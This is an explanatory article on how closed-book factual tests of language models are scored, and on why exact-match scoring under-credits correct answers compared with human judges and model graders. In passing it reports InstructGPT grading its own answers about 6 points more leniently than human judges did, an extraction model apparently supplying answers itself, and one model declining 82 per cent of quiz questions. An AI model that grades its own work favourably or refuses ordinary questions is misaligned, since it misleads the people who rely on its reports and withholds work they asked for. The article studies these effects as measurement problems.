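# Testing what language models know: why exact-match short answers under-report it

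## How a closed-book factual test works

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) until it predicts well. Predicting well requires some information about the world. A model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has, in some sense, learned a fact. Researchers call facts held in the weights *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to facts that a model reads in a document or finds with a search.

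As De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is It Smaller Than a Tennis Ball?*, a model's knowledge is not symbolic, so researchers cannot read off a list of these facts and have had to rely on proxy tasks. The most familiar is a quiz made up of *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer from its weights alone. The tester asks for short answers, compares each with a stored answer, and reports the percentage that match. This percentage, which people often read as the amount the model knows, also depends on how the tester asks, how the model turns probabilities into words, and how the scorer reads the result. A model can lose points at any of these stages for facts that its weights hold.

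### One question from start to finish

Many test questions begin as a *fact triple*, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence), about a Baroque composer. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) takes this example from the public database Wikidata. To turn the triple into a question, a tester writes one template for the relation, such as "Where was [subject] born?", fills in the name, and keeps "Florence" as the *gold answer*, the one that will count as correct. Some tests don't use triples; TriviaQA, for instance, takes its questions and answers from quiz-league websites.

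The tester then puts the question into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The rest of the prompt depends on the kind of model. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with another question or a passage from a blog post. The tester therefore usually puts several solved questions first, which makes a short answer the likely continuation. Each solved question is called a *few-shot example*, and a prompt with none is called *zero-shot*. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to follow instructions, so the tester can ask it the question directly, though it will often reply in one or more full sentences.

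Either kind of model writes its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A decoding rule then turns these probabilities into a string. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt gives the same answer. *Sampling* draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can differ.

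The composer's birthplace shows how much that rule can affect a score. Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large, a 2018 model built to fill gaps in text, the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" with a blank at the end, and listed its five most probable words. Rome ranked just ahead of Florence, but both had a rounded log probability of −1.8, or about 17 per cent each. Naples followed at −1.9. A test that takes only the top word gets Rome every time and awards nothing, while a random draw from the model's probabilities would give the correct answer, Florence, about one time in six. It is unclear whether BERT-large "knew" the answer, because the other two words were Milan and Bologna, and a model that had only recognised the name as Italian might well produce the same five cities.

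Suppose a better model does put Florence first. Its output still needs trimming, because a base model keeps writing after the answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a typical test, in which LLaMA-13B, one of Meta's open models, answered TriviaQA questions with 32 solved examples in the prompt. The researchers kept only the text up to the first line break, comma or full stop.

Next comes normalisation, which removes differences that nobody cares about. The usual routine comes from the official scoring script of a dataset called SQuAD, a copy of which Hugging Face hosts. The script puts the string into lower case, deletes punctuation, drops the words "a", "an" and "the", and closes up extra spaces. "Florence." becomes "florence". The gold answer goes through the same steps, and if the two strings are then identical the answer scores 1, otherwise 0. This is *exact match*. Where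 a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the best result. With $y_i$ for the model's answer to question $i$, $G_i$ for its set of gold answers and $n(\cdot)$ for normalisation, the score over $N$ questions is

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{g \in G_i} \mathbf{1}\left[\,n(y_i) = n(g)\,\right]$$

An answer of "the city of Florence" normalises to "city of florence" and scores 0. The same script also computes F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. One of the three words in "city of florence" appears in the gold answer (a precision of 1/3), and the gold answer's only word appears in the output (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.5.

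### Where the design came from

The parts of this procedure come from research published between 2016 and 2020, and that history explains why the tests required a name as the answer.

The exact-match scorer came from reading comprehension tests. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles and required every answer to be a segment of the passage. They noted that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. About 84 per cent of the answers were names, dates, other numbers or common noun phrases. Exact match was a reasonable choice because whoever was answering could see the right string in the passage, although even human answers matched exactly only 77.0 per cent of the time.

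Petroni and colleagues tested models without giving them a passage to read. Their test, LAMA, turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences with a blank and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. Each model ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens, and the main score was the share of facts for which the gold object ranked first. They included only single-token objects because longer answers need decoding settings, such as beam size and length penalties, which they wrote "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". They also did not ask models to predict the relation, partly because most relations can be worded in many ways and it would be unclear which wording to treat as the gold standard.

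*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the phrase "closed-book question answering", comparing the model to a student who must memorise the material before an exam. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, and trained it further on questions and answers from three existing datasets, without the accompanying documents. They decoded greedily and, for two of the datasets, used SQuAD's normalisation. This scoring method was designed for answers copied from a passage, but they were applying it to answers T5 had generated without one, and they suspected that it marked many correct answers as wrong.

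Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, removed the extra training as well. They tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on the same three datasets, with only a task description or some solved examples in the prompt. The examples also showed what form the answer should take. In a different task, where the model had to supply the last word of a passage, they noted that a few completed blanks let it infer that the answer should be exactly one word.

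These tests came to use single names as answers for practical reasons, not because of a theory that knowledge takes that form. A database keeps names in its object slot, a gap-filling model can produce a one-token name in a single step, and a short script can compare two names without human review. Later work reused both the questions and the answers from these datasets.

Current tests still ask short, closed-book questions, but they often no longer grade answers by string comparison. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives models 1,000 questions to answer without tools, and a second language model, called a *model grader*, labels each free-form response correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also uses a model grader, and it distinguishes responses that give every accepted answer to a question from those that give only some.

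### Splitting the score into its parts

Whatever the scorer, the result of a closed-book test breaks down in the same way:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = s \times p \times c + f$$

Here *s* is the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, *p* is the share of those stored facts that it produces when asked, and *c* is the share of those correct answers that the scorer credits. The last term, *f*, is the share of all questions that earn points through guessing or mistaken credit. Each factor is a share of what remains from the previous stage, so they can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent. The value of *p* depends on *elicitation*, the tester's choices about how to get an answer from the model: prompt, examples, answer format, decoding and any time allowed for thinking.

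In an invented example, a model has *s* = 0.9, *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02. On a test of 1,000 questions, it has 900 of the facts stored and produces 630 of them. The scorer accepts 504, and the model gains another 20 marks by luck or error. Its measured accuracy is 0.524, almost 38 percentage points below the share of facts stored. A second model with *s* = 0.56, *p* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and the same *f* also scores 0.524. The second model lacks 44 per cent of the facts and the first lacks 10 per cent, but this difference doesn't show in the total, which is all the test reports.

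The idea behind separating *s* from *p* appears in earlier work. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that models have difficulty both remembering facts and answering questions about the facts they have remembered. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that leading models now store nearly all the facts in their test but still often fail to recall them.

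GPT-3's scores show how much the total can change while *s* stays fixed. On WebQuestions, a set of questions drawn from web searches, Brown and colleagues measured 14.4 per cent with no examples in the prompt and 41.5 per cent with several. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model cannot have stored more facts in the second. The 27-point gain must have come from *p*, *c* or *f*, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

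The value of *s* always applies to a particular list of facts. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object in *Beyond Questions* that fixed questions cover only the knowledge that a benchmark's designers thought to ask about. The choice of questions is also rarely neutral. Haas and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that three leading models of the time had answered wrongly, so a low score on their test is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of facts in general. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does require that Wikipedia support every answer, which makes it likely that a model saw the fact in training, though it may not have stored it.

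*f* may be negligible for open questions about obscure people, but it was potentially large in LAMA. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the subject of each triple and ranked objects by how often they occurred with that relation in the test data. It got 22.0 per cent of the Wikidata facts right, against 32.3 per cent for BERT-large. Some unknown part of BERT-large's score may also come from guessing common objects. That weakens their argument that LAMA measures a lower bound on what models know. A better template might recover more facts, but the score is a lower bound only if *f* is smaller than the amount of knowledge the test misses.

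Early closed-book scores had a related problem. Many test questions also appeared in the training portions of the same datasets, according to a later analysis that De Bruyn and colleagues cite. With the overlap removed, the accuracy of Facebook's BART model on TriviaQA fell from 26.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If the aim is to measure what a model learned from ordinary text before anyone trained it on quiz questions, nearly all of the original score belongs in *f*.

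Some choices change two terms together. In the research organisation Epoch AI's own runs of the test, published on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of the questions when given them alone, against 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a line to tell models that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. The extra line probably raises *p*, because models now give some stored facts where they used to say "I don't know". It probably also raises *f*, because some of the new guesses will be lucky.

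Comparisons between models have the same problem. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. This 17.6-point gain could have occurred because the newer model stored more of the facts, or because it recalled more of the facts that both models had stored.

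## How exact match marks correct answers wrong

The term *c*, the share of correct answers that the scorer credits, is the easiest part of that formula to check directly, because a person can read the responses that a script rejected. Researchers have done this several times since 2020 and found that *c* depends heavily on how a model writes. Exact match can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as lower all their scores.

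### Three ways to compare two strings

Exact match requires the whole normalised response to equal a gold answer, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words in any order. With |*y*| for the number of words in the response and |*g*| for the number in the gold answer, F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as follows:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{|g|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

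F1 is 0 if the response and the gold answer share no words. A third rule, *contains-match*, gives full marks if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response and zero otherwise.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the gold answer is "1995" and the response is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Exact match scores the response 0. F1 is 0.25, because normalisation removes "the" and leaves seven words, one of which is the gold answer, so precision is 1/7 and recall is 1. Contains-match scores it 1.

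F1 reduces but does not remove the penalty for answering in a full sentence. When the gold answer is a single word, a correct response of *n* words scores 2/(*n* + 1), which falls to 0.1 at 19 words. A wrong answer in the right format can score higher. If the gold answer is "July 4, 1960", the response "July 4, 1976" shares two words out of three and scores 0.67. Contains-match avoids both problems but would give full marks to "1994, 1995 or 1996" when the gold answer is any one of those years.

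The effect on an average score can be large. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about long conversations. The model's average F1 was 18.7, 36.1 or 52.9 per cent, depending on which of three answering prompts was used. The highest score came from a prompt that asked for terse answers, and the paper attributes the whole 34-point range to wordiness.

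### What human judges accepted

Kamalloo and colleagues' check of exact match on open questions is still the most thorough, although the models they tested are now several generations old. They gave 12 systems 301 questions drawn at random from the test set of NQ-open, a collection of real Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia. Ten of the systems retrieved Wikipedia passages before answering. The other two were both OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering without retrieving anything, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with 64.

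Together the systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each one using a search engine, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third judge settled those. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the list of gold answers.

| System | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) | Human judges (%) | Share of correct answers credited by exact match |
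|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 0.45 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 0.78 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 0.74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 0.73 |

The last column is exact-match accuracy divided by human-judged accuracy, which estimates *c*. Exact match accepted nearly four-fifths of the correct answers from DPR, a retrieval system, but fewer than one-fifth of those from zero-shot InstructGPT.

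The difference comes from where each system gets its wording. DPR can only copy a phrase from a passage, and the gold answers are short phrases from Wikipedia, so the two often match. Zero-shot InstructGPT saw no examples of gold answers and tended to write long statements with extra information. The solved examples in the few-shot prompt partly reduced this problem, raising exact match by 21 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4.

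The ranking also changed. Under exact match, EMDR² came first and the two InstructGPT settings came last. The human judges put few-shot InstructGPT first, zero-shot InstructGPT tied with R2-D2 for fourth, and DPR last. Few-shot InstructGPT's lead is weak evidence that it is the best system, since 2.7 points on 301 questions is about eight questions. But zero-shot InstructGPT's rise from the bottom is far too large to be sampling noise.

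Kamalloo and colleagues compare the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put every pair of systems in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.23 between exact match and human judgement, and 0.37 between F1 and human judgement. In their published accuracies, exact match and human judgement put 39 of the 66 pairs of the twelve systems in the same order and 24 in opposite orders, with three ties. Seventeen of those 24 pairs include one or both of the InstructGPT settings. Among the ten retrieval systems alone, tau is about 0.65. Exact match therefore ranked systems that wrote in a similar style tolerably well, but failed when a model with a different style joined the comparison.

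### The kinds of correct answer that exact match rejects

The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them into six classes:

| Class | Example of two answers that do not match |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Same quantity, written differently | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" |
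| Different granularity | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the US flag gained its 50th star |
| Question with many valid answers | "the United States Postal Service", missing from the gold answers for an example of a government monopoly |
| Ambiguous question | "May 07, 2018" and "February 26, 2018", for when the next episode of a series airs |
| Wrong gold answer | Gold answer "K'iche", correct answer "Mestizos", for the largest ethnic group in Mexico |

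Differences in wording accounted for 50.3 per cent of the rejections, questions with many valid answers for 20.6 per cent, and granularity for 15.0 per cent. Ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers together accounted for another 14 per cent. The wording class includes answers like the Michael Jordan sentence, which contain the gold string within an explanation and made up 10.1 per cent of all rejections. It also includes trivial mismatches, such as "s-block" failing to match "s block" because normalisation deletes the hyphen and produces "sblock".

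Some classes of rejected answers are better evidence of knowledge than others. The answer "B. R. Ambedkar" clearly refers to the same person as the gold answer. But the judges also treated "the 16th century" as equivalent to "1524", and a model could give the century without having stored the year. If the tested fact is the year, that credit belongs in *f*, the points gained by luck or error. The human-judged scores may therefore be somewhat too high, though this is hardly a concern for the half of the rejections that were differences of wording.

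Kamalloo and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with software, and found that it marked some wrong answers correct. The judges had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, 47 of which contained statements they could not trace to any source. Of those 47, InstructGPT accepted 30 when it acted as the grader, a smaller model trained to compare answers accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. In one invented answer, InstructGPT described in convincing detail how Jack Nicholson won the best actor Oscar in 1975, but he won it in 1976. When InstructGPT graded its own zero-shot answers, its accuracy came out at 77.1 per cent, almost 6 points higher than when the human judges graded them.

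### Earlier evidence from a competition

The problem was visible before models like InstructGPT. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to build question-answering systems that used as little disk space as possible. The questions came from the same Google queries and had up to five gold answers each. After scoring by exact match, the organisers sent the leading systems' answers to three raters, who marked each one "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect".

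Microsoft's system scored 54.0 per cent by exact match. It scored 65.8 per cent when raters counted only definitely correct answers, and 78.1 per cent when they also counted possibly correct ones. Across the eight systems the raters assessed, exact match accepted 76 to 85 per cent of the definitely correct answers, close to the figure for DPR. The leading entries all looked up answers in passages or stored question-answer pairs, so their wording stayed close to that of the gold answers.

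Exact match ranked the wrong system first twice. In the unrestricted track, Microsoft led Facebook by 0.11 points on exact match, but the raters put Facebook ahead by 1.6. Among systems under 500 MiB, a joint entry from University College London and Facebook led one from the Korean company NAVER by 33.4 to 32.1 per cent on exact match, but NAVER led by 42.2 to 39.4 per cent on answers the raters judged definitely correct.

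Min and colleagues then examined 50 questions on which raters had judged a rejected answer definitely correct. In 60 per cent of them, the answer meant the same as the gold answer, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". The gap between exact match and human ratings widens when "possibly correct" answers also count, mostly because some questions are ambiguous. One asked who has the most Super Bowl rings, which could mean a player, a team, or any person including coaches, and the raters disagreed about which readings were valid. On the half of the test set that nobody found ambiguous, human scores were nearly the same with or without the "possibly correct" answers, and the ranking of the systems by human rating did not change.

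### A rise from 8 per cent to 60 per cent

Exact match should penalize models that answer from memory more than retrieval systems, which copy much of their wording. El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, tested eight small instruction-tuned models on 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. They scored the answers in three ways. Exact match accepted only the main name in Wikidata, alias matching also accepted Wikidata's alternative names, and "fuzzy" matching accepted any response that contained one of those names.

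A follow-up, *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025), gives the result for one model, Mistral-7B, as a rise in F1 from 7.8 to 60.1 per cent. This F1 differs from the word-overlap score above. The legal study let models reply "I don't know", and defined precision as correct answers divided by questions answered and recall as correct answers divided by all questions. F1 combines the two, so it behaves much like ordinary accuracy.

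The original paper reports only precision and recall. With solved examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B had a precision of 8.1 and a recall of 7.6 under exact match, which give an F1 of 7.8. Under fuzzy matching, it had a precision of 63.0 and a recall of 59.4, which give an F1 of 61.1. The later paper's figure of 60.1 corresponds to the fuzzy scores from the zero-shot prompt, so it may have paired numbers from two different runs. With solved examples in both cases, F1 rises from 7.8 to 61.1. The one-point difference doesn't affect the argument.

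The middle method, which accepts aliases, raised Mistral-7B's precision only from 8.1 to 11.1, so the model's main fault under exact match was that it put the name inside a longer reply. SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B with further training on legal text, went from 35.6 to 73.2 with aliases and to 81.2 with fuzzy matching. It mostly gave bare names, but often in a different form from Wikidata's. The ranking again changed with the scoring method, and Mistral-7B rose from last place to third.

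The fuzzy scores call for more caution than those of Kamalloo and colleagues because no human judge checked all the answers. El Hamdani and colleagues give an example of a false positive. When asked which jurisdiction the case *Rummel v. Estelle* belongs to, a model could reply that it "applies to the state of Louisiana, United States". The reply is wrong, but it contains the gold answer, "United States". They inspected such cases and wrote rules to catch them. But more than a third of the questions in the dataset are about jurisdiction, and a long reply about an American case is quite likely to mention the United States whatever else it gets wrong. Some of the 53-point rise may therefore be false positives (*f*).

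### The gap in recent models

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) scored the same responses by exact match and with a model grader, Qwen3-14B. The responses came from nanochat, a family of small open models whose pre-training text is entirely public. The researchers could therefore search that text and keep only questions whose answers the models had a chance to learn, which were about two-thirds of those in Natural Questions (the source of NQ-open) and 71 per cent of those in SQuAD.

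On Natural Questions, one of the largest versions scored 25.0 per cent closed-book by exact match and 28.3 per cent by the grader. On SQuAD, it scored 16.7 and 22.8 per cent. Across the five versions large enough to answer a useful number of questions, the gap was about 3 points on Natural Questions and 5 to 7 on SQuAD.

These gaps are much smaller than InstructGPT's 59 points, but they don't show that the problem has gone away. Gu and colleagues describe their exact match as a check on whether a gold answer appears in the model's output, which is closer to contains-match. Their results support that reading, because when they put a relevant passage from the training text in the prompt, one version scored 51.6 by exact match and 49.2 by the grader. A strict comparison of whole strings would seldom accept answers that a grader rejects, but a search for the gold string within a longer reply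 easily could. If they did use such a search, their scores already counted correct answers that included extra words, and the remaining gap mainly reflects aliases, synonyms and granularity.

Their data also give a rough estimate of *f*. On questions whose answers they could not find in the training text, the standard 1.9-billion-parameter version scored 0.8 per cent on Natural Questions and 1.5 per cent on SQuAD. Luck and mistaken credit therefore add little to a small model's score when most of the answers are obscure.

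*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compares two ways of scoring GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One is strict exact match. The other is a two-step score, in which a second model extracts a single answer from the response and a script checks whether that extract contains a gold answer. Extracting a single answer stops the model from earning credit by listing many guesses. Even so, the model scored much higher by the two-step method than by exact match, with 60.1 per cent against 36.5 on TriviaQA and 30.7 against 6.0 on Natural Questions.

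Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good responses and makes similar ones more likely. The reward was 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a response that contained the gold answer among other words, so dropping the extra words raised the reward. Exact match rose by 27.1 points and the two-step score by 9.9. Much of the exact-match gain probably came from a change in how the model wrote its answers.

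### Where exact match survives, and where it works

Exact match remains common. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes exact match and multiple choice as the two dominant ways to evaluate language models. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report for a Chinese open model, labels its TriviaQA and SimpleQA scores "EM" when comparing base models, though NanoKnow shows that this label can refer to more than one scoring rule. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports both exact match and token F1 on QuAC, a set of questions about passages, using the same normalisation as SQuAD.

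Exact match is also a convenient reward for training, since a script can score millions of answers with very little computation. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes it as a typical reward for models that learn to search, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares it with rewards based on F1. With an exact-match reward, a model gets no credit for a correct answer if its wording doesn't match the reference.

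Exact matching does little harm when an answer has one usual form, such as a postal code or a year. El Hamdani and colleagues left dates of birth and postal codes out of their 2025 dataset because, they argued, such answers follow well-documented patterns and exact matching can already handle them. Exact matching works for full dates only if the prompt fixes the format, because "4 July 1960" does not match "July 4, 1960".

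Exact match can reject a correct number because it is written differently from the gold answer. *PoTRE* (2026) lists "7/5" among the rejected answers, where the gold answer was 1.4. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step about passages and had people judge a sample of the answers. None of the sampled answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B matched exactly, often because the gold answer was a plain number such as 93.5 and the model had added a percentage sign or a unit such as "years". Averaged over the other seven models, the correlation between exact match and human verdicts on individual answers was 0.22, against 0.85 for the best model grader. SQuAD's normalisation can also make exact match accept a wrong number, because it deletes the decimal point and turns both 9.35 and 93.5 into "935".

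Exact match works best when the question fixes both the content and the form of the answer. *ReCoQA* (2026), a test on real-estate data, scored four models by exact match and with a model grader, and the two scores never differed by more than about 0.3 percentage points. *ReCoQA* prefers exact match because the grader rejected correct lists whose items were in a different order and accepted lists of items when a question asked "how many".

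## Graders that judge meaning, and the errors they make

Every replacement for exact match accepts more wordings of an answer, but it can still reject a correct answer, which lowers *c*, or credit a wrong one, which raises *f*. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both errors for several scorers on the same set of answers. Five systems from 2023 had given these answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Human annotators looked up the facts without seeing the gold answers, and judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect.

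| Scorer | Average credit given to wrong answers (%) | Average credit withheld from correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| Token F1 | 6.9 | 66.6 |
| Contains-match | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| BEM (trained classifier) | 39.5 | 15.3 |
| PEDANTS (trained classifier) | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| Model grader answering yes or no | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| FactForm (model grader with retrieved facts) | 7.3 | 8.2 |

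Feng and colleagues sampled separately from answers that earlier judges had marked correct and incorrect, so disputed answers are probably more common in their sample than in an ordinary test. The table is therefore better for comparing scorers than for estimating *c*.

### Alias lists, patterns and string searches

The smallest change to exact match is to add a list of aliases, like the alternative Wikidata names in El Hamdani and colleagues' legal study. The usual error with such a list is a missing name. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a failed match doesn't prove that the model made something up, because the list may have left out a valid answer.

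An alias list can also credit a wrong answer if it includes names for the wrong thing, which can happen when the list is built automatically and two people share a name. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, looked up the people and places in a question dataset on Wikidata and found more than one matching entry about 30 per cent of the time. They took the entry with the lowest identification number, then filtered out descriptions that did not fit the question.

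A regular expression is a search pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, that can extract the answer from a model's response for scoring. Researchers often use these patterns on multiple-choice tests, where a model may write several paragraphs before choosing an option. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 such responses from eight small open models and record which option each one chose. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the patterns and the human readers was 0.98 when the prompt fixed the answer's format but 0.84 when the models reasoned step by step. On the step-by-step responses, kappa between two human readers was 0.97.

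On one benchmark, the patterns found no answer in 8.2 per cent of the step-by-step responses, and each of these counted as wrong. Replacing the patterns with xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option, raised average accuracy from 57.6 to 60.3 per cent. But xFinder also made the opposite error, extracting an answer from responses that had no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line gave another. Human readers would mark these as having no valid answer, but the larger version of xFinder did so for only 1.9 per cent of them.

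They also gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous responses to school science questions. In one of these tests, the larger version assigned an option to 67.6 per cent of the responses, and that option was correct 82.3 per cent of the time. It seems to have been answering some of the questions itself, which would give the tested model points for answers that xFinder had supplied.

Contains-match searches the whole response for a gold answer, so it needs no pattern. In a smaller pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and credited none of the 26 wrong ones. Contains-match rejected 19 of the correct answers and credited two of the wrong ones. It gives full marks to a response that lists several candidates including the gold answer, and to one that says the answer is *not* Paris when the gold answer is Paris. It still rejects correct answers that use different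 wording or a different date format.

### Trained classifiers

A trained equivalence classifier takes the question, the gold answer and the response, and scores how likely the two answers are to be equivalent. It costs much less to run than a large language model. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built PEDANTS for this reason and took its marking rules from the trivia community.

In Feng and colleagues' comparison, PEDANTS and the older BEM rejected fewer correct answers than contains-match did, but they gave wrong answers 30 to 40 per cent credit on average. This made them the most lenient scorers in the table, much more lenient than the model graders. If a model guesses often, a scorer like this could add many points to *f*.

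General measures of text similarity do worse than string matching. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to score how similar two texts are. Answers that score above a chosen cut-off are marked correct. On Natural Questions, BERTScore agreed with human judges on 68 to 76 per cent of answers, depending on which system wrote them, while string matching agreed on 80 to 90 per cent.

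### The first model graders

Wang and colleagues' study also includes an early measurement of model graders. They collected answers to 4,958 questions from a retrieval system, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and themselves judged every answer against the gold answers. Contains-match was too strict with all four language models by about the same amount, scoring them 14 to 17 points below the human verdicts on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 points below on TriviaQA. In the main results, only ChatGPT and the retrieval system change places in the rankings, and only on Natural Questions, although Wang and colleagues write that the rankings diverge significantly.

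GPT-3.5 then graded the same answers with a yes or no. On Natural Questions, it correctly graded 93.6 per cent of the retrieval system's short answers but only 69.5 per cent of Bing Chat's long ones. A second human judge was right at least 95 per cent of the time on every system. GPT-3.5's errors led it to rank Bing Chat last of the five systems, although the human judges had ranked it first. GPT-3.5 also accepted "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy" as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the gold answer was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh".

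Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the grader's accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 80.4 per cent but lowered it on the short answers to 90.2 per cent. A grader that works well on one style of answer may therefore need to be checked again on another.

### The SimpleQA prompt

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test whose grading prompt several later studies have adapted. It has 4,326 questions, and two people had to reach the same answer independently before a question could stay in. The grader sees the question, the gold answer and the response, and returns one letter that stands for one of three labels. The prompt explains the labels with example answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

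| Label | Rule | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the gold answer and does not contradict it | "sasha and malia obama" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the gold answer, even with a hedge | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the full gold answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know" |

Other rules require the grader to accept misspelt names and answers that leave out details the question already implies. For example, if the question asked for a city and the gold answer is "San Francisco, California", then "San Francisco" is correct.

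Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 were right, so it rejected about 1.6 per cent of the correct answers. Another 28 involved faults in the questions or gold answers, such as dates on which reputable sources disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark is faulty, and a model with perfect knowledge could lose points on those questions.

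Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions for SimpleQA Verified. Faulty gold answers account for only a small part of the reduction. They removed 1,231 questions that shared a source page with another question, 431 near-duplicates, 809 whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and 637 to balance topics and answer types. One group of 119 similar questions was about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed another 145 because the sources were conflicting or ambiguous, and the last 73 because leading models all answered them correctly.

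To find weaknesses in the grading prompt, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with random sampling and read those whose labels varied most. One weakness was the original rule for numbers, which required a match to the last significant figure of the gold answer. Its examples accepted 115,000 for "120k" but rejected 113,000. They instead added an acceptable range to each gold answer where an approximate figure would do. The gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 now counts as correct.

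These ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Some of that gain probably comes from a better *c*, but a model can also give an answer within the range by estimating.

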